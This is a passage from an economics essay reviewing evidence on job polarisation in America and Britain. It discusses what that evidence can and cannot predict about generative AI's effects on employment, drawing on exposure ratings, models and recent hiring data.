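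Not everyone agrees that growth at the top stopped. *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2024) describes employment growth in 2000–2010 as "highly polarized", with large gains at both ends. Hunt and Nunn also found clear polarisation in that decade. The choice of end year probably explains part of the disagreement. Autor's period without growth at the top ended in 2007, before a recession in which middling occupations lost between 5% and 15% of their jobs and professional and managerial ones lost almost none. Losses in the middle raise the top occupations' share of employment even if few new professional jobs appear. There is little dispute that low-paid jobs in America gained share in the 2000s and middling ones lost it.

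Deming and colleagues found much weaker polarisation between 2010 and 2016, and none afterwards. Between 2016 and 2022, low-paid and middle-paid occupations each fell by about 2 percentage points as a share of employment, while high-paid occupations rose by slightly more than 4. This is occupational upgrading, which is close to what skill-biased technical change would predict.

Deming and colleagues find that low-paid service jobs grew quickly in the 1990s and 2000s but stalled in the early 2010s. Food service and personal care then lost many jobs in the pandemic and had recovered only some of them by 2024. By then, service employment was back to about its level of twenty years earlier, except in health support, which includes home health aides. Retail sales jobs fell by 850,000 between 2013 and 2023, from 7.5% of employment to 5.7%, while the economy added more than 19 million jobs. At the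 other end of the pay scale, jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics rose from 6.5% of employment in 2010 to nearly 10% in 2024, mostly because of growth in computing.

The pandemic makes the most recent figures hard to interpret, but it cannot have caused a stall that began almost a decade earlier. In Hunt and Nunn's separate data, which end in 2018, the lowest-paid occupations also lost share after 2012. Technology may not be the main reason either. Deming and colleagues link the stall in service jobs more closely to a shortage of workers and rising wages at the bottom, though they do attribute the loss of retail jobs to better online shopping technology. Sales assistants were among the "lousy" jobs that grew in Goos and Manning's British data, so being badly paid and outside the routine, middle-paid group did not protect a job permanently.

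### Britain after 1999

The original pattern lasted longer in Britain than in Autor's American data, where growth at the top stopped. Manning (2014), in *Lovely and lousy jobs*, ranked British occupations by pay, divided them into tenths and compared their shares of employment in 2002 and 2010. The share in high-wage occupations grew rapidly, and the share in low-wage ones, such as shop assistants and care workers, grew modestly. Clerical and manufacturing jobs in the middle lost share.

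After that the evidence is mixed. Oesch and Piccitto split their period into three and found that the UK polarised by earnings in the 1990s and early 2000s, but had strong upgrading between 2008 and 2015. Europe's statistical office changed its job codes in 2011, and they warn that this may have exaggerated the shift. They checked their results by converting the codes the other way round, but only for the ranking by education and the period as a whole, so the check does not settle whether the UK stopped polarising by pay.

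Morris and Oesch (2025), in *Uneven shifts*, used the same survey for 1996 to 2018 and found upgrading in every region of the UK. They ranked jobs mainly by education, which had shown upgrading before. More surprisingly, they also found upgrading when they ranked jobs by income. They started four years later than Oesch and Piccitto, and they ranked occupations by incomes in 2009–14 instead of earnings in 2002. Such choices can remove the growth at the bottom, which suggests it was never large. It was not large in Goos and Manning's original figures either.

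*Polarised upgrading* (Oesch, Morris and Westenberger, 2025) uses census data to cover a longer period, comparing England and Wales in 1991 and 2021. It matches occupations between the two years using a survey coded under both the old and new occupational classifications, then divides them into fifths by median pay. In each of the ten large cities studied, the number of jobs grew fastest in the top fifth and next fastest in the bottom fifth, and fell in the middle fifth. Across England and Wales, employment rose by 31% overall, while the number of office clerks fell by 15% and the number of production workers by 29%.

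Those figures are changes in the number of jobs, but polarisation concerns shares of employment. In London the number of service and sales workers grew by 57%, but their share did not rise because so many professional and managerial jobs also appeared. Across England and Wales the service and sales share rose only slightly. It rose by four to six percentage points in Birmingham, Nottingham and Sheffield, so these poorer cities came closer to polarisation by this measure than London did.

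The census comparison has only two dates, one of them during the pandemic, so it cannot establish when the low-paid jobs appeared. All the growth could have come before 2008, which would be consistent with Oesch and Piccitto's finding that Britain polarised first and upgraded later, as America did.

The studies disagree mainly about the bottom of the scale:

| Study | Country | Period | Unit | Ranking | Result |
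|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt and Nunn | US | 1973–2018 | Workers | Own real wage | Top band grows, middle and bottom shrink |
| Hunt and Nunn | US | 1973–2018 | Occupations | Average pay | Low-paid share rises only in 2002–12 |
| Autor | US | 1999–2007 | Occupations | Average pay | Growth at the bottom, none at the top |
| Deming and colleagues | US | 2000–10 | Occupations | Average pay | Polarisation |
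| Deming and colleagues | US | 2016–22 | Occupations | Average pay | Upgrading |
| Oesch and Piccitto | Germany, Spain, Sweden | 1992–2015 | Occupations | Earnings, education, prestige, satisfaction | Upgrading on all four |
| Oesch and Piccitto | UK | 1992–2015 | Occupations | Earnings | Polarisation, but upgrading after 2008 |
| Oesch and Piccitto | UK | 1992–2015 | Occupations | Education, prestige, satisfaction | Upgrading |
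| Manning | Britain | 2002–10 | Occupations | Pay | Polarisation |
| Morris and Oesch | UK | 1996–2018 | Occupations | Education, with income as a check | Upgrading on both |
| Oesch and colleagues | England and Wales (ten cities) | 1991–2021 | Occupations | Median pay | Job numbers rise most at the top, then the bottom, and fall in the middle |

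## What the findings can and cannot tell us about AI

People who use job polarisation to forecast the effects of AI borrow both a method and a result from Goos and Manning. The method is to work out which tasks a machine can do, find the jobs that contain those tasks, and see where those jobs fall on the pay scale. The result is that the middle of the scale shrinks. This result came from applying the method to the machines of the late twentieth century, and applying it to machines that do different tasks can give a different result.

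### The old winners and losers, rated for AI

Researchers use measures of AI exposure to attempt the first step. In *London's workforce exposure to generative artificial intelligence* (2026), Greater London Authority economist Dwan-O'Reilly applied a 2025 International Labour Organization measure to 412 British occupations. The measure scores each task by how far generative AI could automate it. An occupation reaches the top rating, Level 4, only if its tasks score consistently high. Occupations that mix automatable tasks with others get Levels 1 to 3. Of the 412 occupations, 292 have only limited exposure.

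Some of the occupations that grew or shrank in Goos and Manning's data have close modern equivalents:

| Occupation | 1979–99 | Closest occupation today | Exposure to generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care assistants | Grew fast | Care workers and home carers | Limited |
| Software engineers | Grew fast | Programmers and software developers | Level 3 |
| Management consultants and business analysts | Grew fast | Management consultants and business analysts | Level 2 |
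| Clerks | Lost share | Book-keepers, payroll managers and wages clerks | Level 4 |
| Grinding machine setters | Shrank | Metal machining setters | Limited |
| Print compositors | Shrank | Pre-press technicians | Level 1 |

The numbers of software engineers and care assistants grew at about the same rate when computers could do neither job. Generative AI can do much of a software engineer's work but little of a care assistant's. Machine setters, whose numbers fell sharply in the earlier period, are hardly exposed to generative AI. Clerical work is the only one of the six occupations that was vulnerable to the earlier technology and is also highly exposed to generative AI.

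The pattern across the pay scale is also different, because exposure in London is not greatest in the middle. The Level 4 administrative jobs there mostly fall between the 10th and 30th percentiles of earnings, while many people between the 70th and 90th are professionals at Levels 2 and 3. London is unusual, though, with 46% of its workers in exposed occupations, compared with 38% across the UK.

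These ratings reflect what generative AI could do in early 2025, so a programmer's rating may already be too low, and they don't cover robots. They also can't show whether AI will help workers or replace them. Chartered accountants and call-centre workers are both at Level 3, but an accountant who gets through the paperwork faster may win more clients, while a call centre that uses software to answer the same number of calls needs fewer people.

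### Manning's own view

In an article from autumn 2013, Manning wrote that there was "no reason to think" the jobs affected by technology would always be middle-skill ones. He argued that if computers became better than doctors at diagnosing illness and prescribing treatment, demand for doctors would fall. Nurses, who earned slightly more than average, were in growing demand because the population was ageing and computers could not yet replace them.

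Radiology has since provided a partial test of the doctor example. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon read scans better. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, American regulators have now cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, and the country is short of radiologists. The software finds abnormalities, but radiologists also check them against the patient's history, decide how urgent they are and sign the report. The case shows that a machine can take over a central task without reducing demand for the job, but it doesn't refute Manning, whose prediction depended on machines doing much more of a doctor's work.

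In Robohub's 2016 interview *The Robot Economy*, Manning said new technology has no net effect on the share of people in work. He argued that cheaper production lowers prices and consumers spend the savings on other things, which mostly creates more jobs of existing kinds. He opposed taxing automation and preferred to tax high earners more and give the money to low earners.

He set out the theory behind this in slides for a Bank of England talk in May 2018. There Manning, in *The Labour Market Impact of New Technology*, drew on work with the economist Francesco Caselli. The simplest version starts from the fact that workers receive whatever output is left after paying for capital:

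W·L = F(L, K, θ) − P·(r + δ)·K

Better technology raises total output. Firms will also buy more machines, but only until the last one just pays for itself, so the extra machines do not reduce the gain. If capital gets no more expensive, the gain must go to workers, even if the technology replaces labour.

The result is weaker when there are many kinds of worker. New technology cannot make every kind worse off, and the average wage must rise if capital goods get cheaper relative to consumer goods, but the winners could be a small group. The model also compares the economy before and after it has fully adjusted, so it leaves out what happens to people during the adjustment. It assumes competition too. If technology lets firms charge higher mark-ups or pay workers less than they produce, wages can fall. Manning put this first in his list of things to worry about.

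Manning also tested a famous forecast by the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who in 2013 estimated each American occupation's probability of automation. Across more than 700 occupations, those probabilities explained less than 2% of the variation in employment growth between 2012 and 2017, compared with about 7% for 2000 to 2011, before the forecast was made. Manning was not surprised that the forecast fit the earlier period better, because its scores came from the same sort of task data that economists had used to explain the effects of earlier technology.

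These slides contain Manning's latest traceable remarks on future technology. They are more than eight years old and predate ChatGPT by four years, so we cannot infer from them what he thinks of today's AI.

### Why the line between routine and nonroutine moved

The original hypothesis assumed that a machine needs explicit rules. According to Susskind (2021), in *Technological Unemployment*, this assumption reflected how programmers built AI in the 1980s. They asked human experts to explain their reasoning and turned the answers into instructions, so they couldn't automate a task if the experts couldn't explain how they did it.

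Later systems learned from examples instead. Susskind describes one from Stanford University that learned to recognise skin cancer from 129,450 past cases, without anyone writing down rules, and matched 21 dermatologists. Some of its developers later worried that it had partly learned to spot rulers, which doctors tend to place beside suspicious marks before photographing them. Susskind replies that it still beat doctors on photographs it had not seen, but this answers the worry only if those photographs had no rulers in them. Whether or not it does, machines can now do some nonroutine work. Cars can do a good deal of driving in traffic, which was one of the original examples of such work.

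In *The Labor Market Impacts of Technological Change* (2022), Autor rejected part of the theory he had helped to develop. The theory treats a job as a bundle of tasks that a firm can give to people or machines, and holds that computers can do only the routine ones. Autor argued that AI overturns the second claim because it can learn things that people know but cannot spell out, such as what makes a chair a chair. The first claim survives, but without the second it yields far fewer definite predictions, which is why Autor called the present an era of "vast uncertainty".

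Autor speculated that AI would take over decisions that managers and professionals make, which could hurt graduates without a postgraduate degree. He compared them to the high school graduates of around 1900, an elite who earned good money as bookkeepers and clerks until their qualification lost most of its value. He expected low-paid service work to change more slowly, because robots work poorly in untidy places, wages are low and customers often want a person. If so, AI would put pressure on jobs some way above the old middle and leave many lousy jobs alone, which roughly matches the London ratings.

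Two years later, Autor (2024) argued more hopefully in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* that AI could help people with moderate training do work now reserved for experts. American nurse practitioners, for example, already diagnose and prescribe, which only doctors used to do. Good software could support more people in roles like that. This would create middling jobs, but only if AI helps less expert workers without replacing them, and rules let them take on more responsibility.

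In 2022, six months before ChatGPT was released, Autor did not foresee labour ever ceasing to be scarce. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) include that outcome as one of two scenarios. In it, cheaper and more capable machines remove the economic value of human expertise. Few people could then earn much from any job, so asking which part of the pay scale shrinks would miss most of the problem.

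### Profit and power

Acemoglu and Jonas Loebbing, an economist in Munich, argue in the *Journal of Political Economy* that cost is a second reason why automation hit middle-wage jobs first. A machine that can do a task may still not be worth buying. Loebbing explains in LMU Faculty of Economics' *Automation and Polarization* (2026) that workers at the bottom were paid too little to be worth replacing, and work at the top was too complex for machines to do well. In the middle, wages were high enough and tasks simple enough to make automation worthwhile.

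Some invented numbers show how this works, and how it could stop working:

| Type of task | Worker, per hour | Machine, per hour of equivalent work | Machine at half the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | £9 | £10 | £5 |
| Middling | £16 | £12 | £6 |
| Complex | £40 | £100 | £50 |

At first, only tasks of middling complexity are worth automating, which produces job polarisation. When machines get cheaper, simple tasks become worth automating too, while complex ones still are not. Job losses are then heaviest at the bottom of the pay scale rather than in the middle.

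Acemoglu and Loebbing fitted their model to changes in American wages between 1980 and 2016–17, then simulated an AI-like rise in the productivity of machines. In the simulation, the lower a worker's wage, the greater the risk of displacement. A higher minimum wage also raises this risk by making low-paid workers more expensive to employ. Loebbing calls the AI simulation more speculative than the rest of the work, and its results fit poorly with the exposure ratings. A care worker's low wage gives no protection once machines are cheap, but generative AI cannot lift someone out of bed, so the prediction for care work depends on capable, cheap robots. The prediction is more plausible for low-paid office work.

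Simon Johnson, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize and chairs the UK's new AI Economics Institute, told the *Financial Times* in June 2026 that he expects more polarisation. According to a summary of the interview, Traders Union's *UK AI institute chair warns companies are using AI to replace white-collar workers*, he was most concerned about people in the lower middle of the income distribution and young people choosing careers. He sees a danger in companies using AI to replace office staff without also creating new tasks that need human expertise. Clerical workers fit that description well. But job polarisation in Goos and Manning's sense would also require lousy jobs' share of employment to rise, which depends on where the displaced clerks go.

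Bivens and Zipperer (2024), of the Economic Policy Institute, reject the starting point of all these forecasts. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, they argue that economists blame technology for inequality because those economists assume labour markets are competitive. Like Mishel and colleagues, Bivens and Zipperer instead blame weaker unions, a lower minimum wage and high unemployment, all of which give employers more power to set pay. Employers with that power can also use new technology to keep more of what workers produce.

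Their best evidence comes from the late 1990s, when the internet spread, productivity accelerated and ordinary American workers did well because unemployment was low. This shows that technology need not hurt workers in general, but particular groups, such as clerks whose jobs disappear, can still lose out when the average worker gains. Their view is also closer to Manning's than it looks, since his guarantee of higher wages fails when firms gain market power.

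The institute has not become more worried. At a webinar in May 2026, Bivens and Zipperer called their alarm about AI and jobs "pretty low", according to notes from the Economic Policy Institute (2026). They described direct studies of job losses as "fairly neutral" and suspected some "AI-washing", in which companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. They added that if AI did cause unprecedented job losses, ownership would have to be redistributed, because otherwise only the owners of the AI and of the businesses it made more productive would gain.

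### What has happened to employment so far

British Progress' *Are we worrying about the wrong workers?* reports that employment in Britain rose by 5% to 10% in the occupations most exposed to AI, depending on the measure, and fell by 2% to 4% in the least exposed, such as bricklayers and street cleaners. Figures up to March 2026 did not change the conclusion. AI probably did not cause the losses in jobs it can barely do, so the fall in manual work does not support Acemoglu and Loebbing's prediction.

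Job advertisements look worse than employment. *Generative AI* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, found that new online vacancies had fallen more than twice as much in the most exposed roles as in the least exposed since mid-2022. This and the employment finding can both be true, because when a firm keeps its staff but stops recruiting, its vacancies fall long before its employment does. But mid-2022 came before ChatGPT and during a hiring boom, so some of the fall in vacancies would probably have happened anyway.

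If firms are hiring less, young people should be affected first, and the best-known American study suggests that they have been. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, a large payroll company, to follow employment by age and occupation. They compared jobs within the same firms so that they would not mistake a company-wide downturn for an effect of AI. The August 2025 version found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations had no such decline.

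The timing makes the findings hard to interpret. British Progress' *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story* points out that entry-level hiring reacts to every economic shock, and that the pandemic, higher energy prices and higher interest rates all arrived within a few years of generative AI. Some of these are weak alternative explanations. It is not obvious, for example, why higher interest rates should affect exposed occupations more than others. Working from home is a stronger alternative. Jobs done on a computer are both exposed to AI and easy to do remotely, and if beginners are harder to train remotely, firms may prefer experienced staff. Comparing jobs within a firm does not rule out this explanation.

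The evidence on beginners also complicates Autor's hope for middling jobs. Dwan-O'Reilly cites research in which AI raised productivity most among inexperienced workers, as Autor's argument requires. But a firm whose senior programmers can hand simple work to AI may still want fewer juniors, even if each junior is more productive.

Goos and Manning's way of measuring jobs could miss such a change completely. If a firm replaces ten junior programmers with ten senior ones, the number of programmers stays the same and their median pay goes up. The data would show a well-paid job becoming better paid, but not the ten people who didn't get hired.
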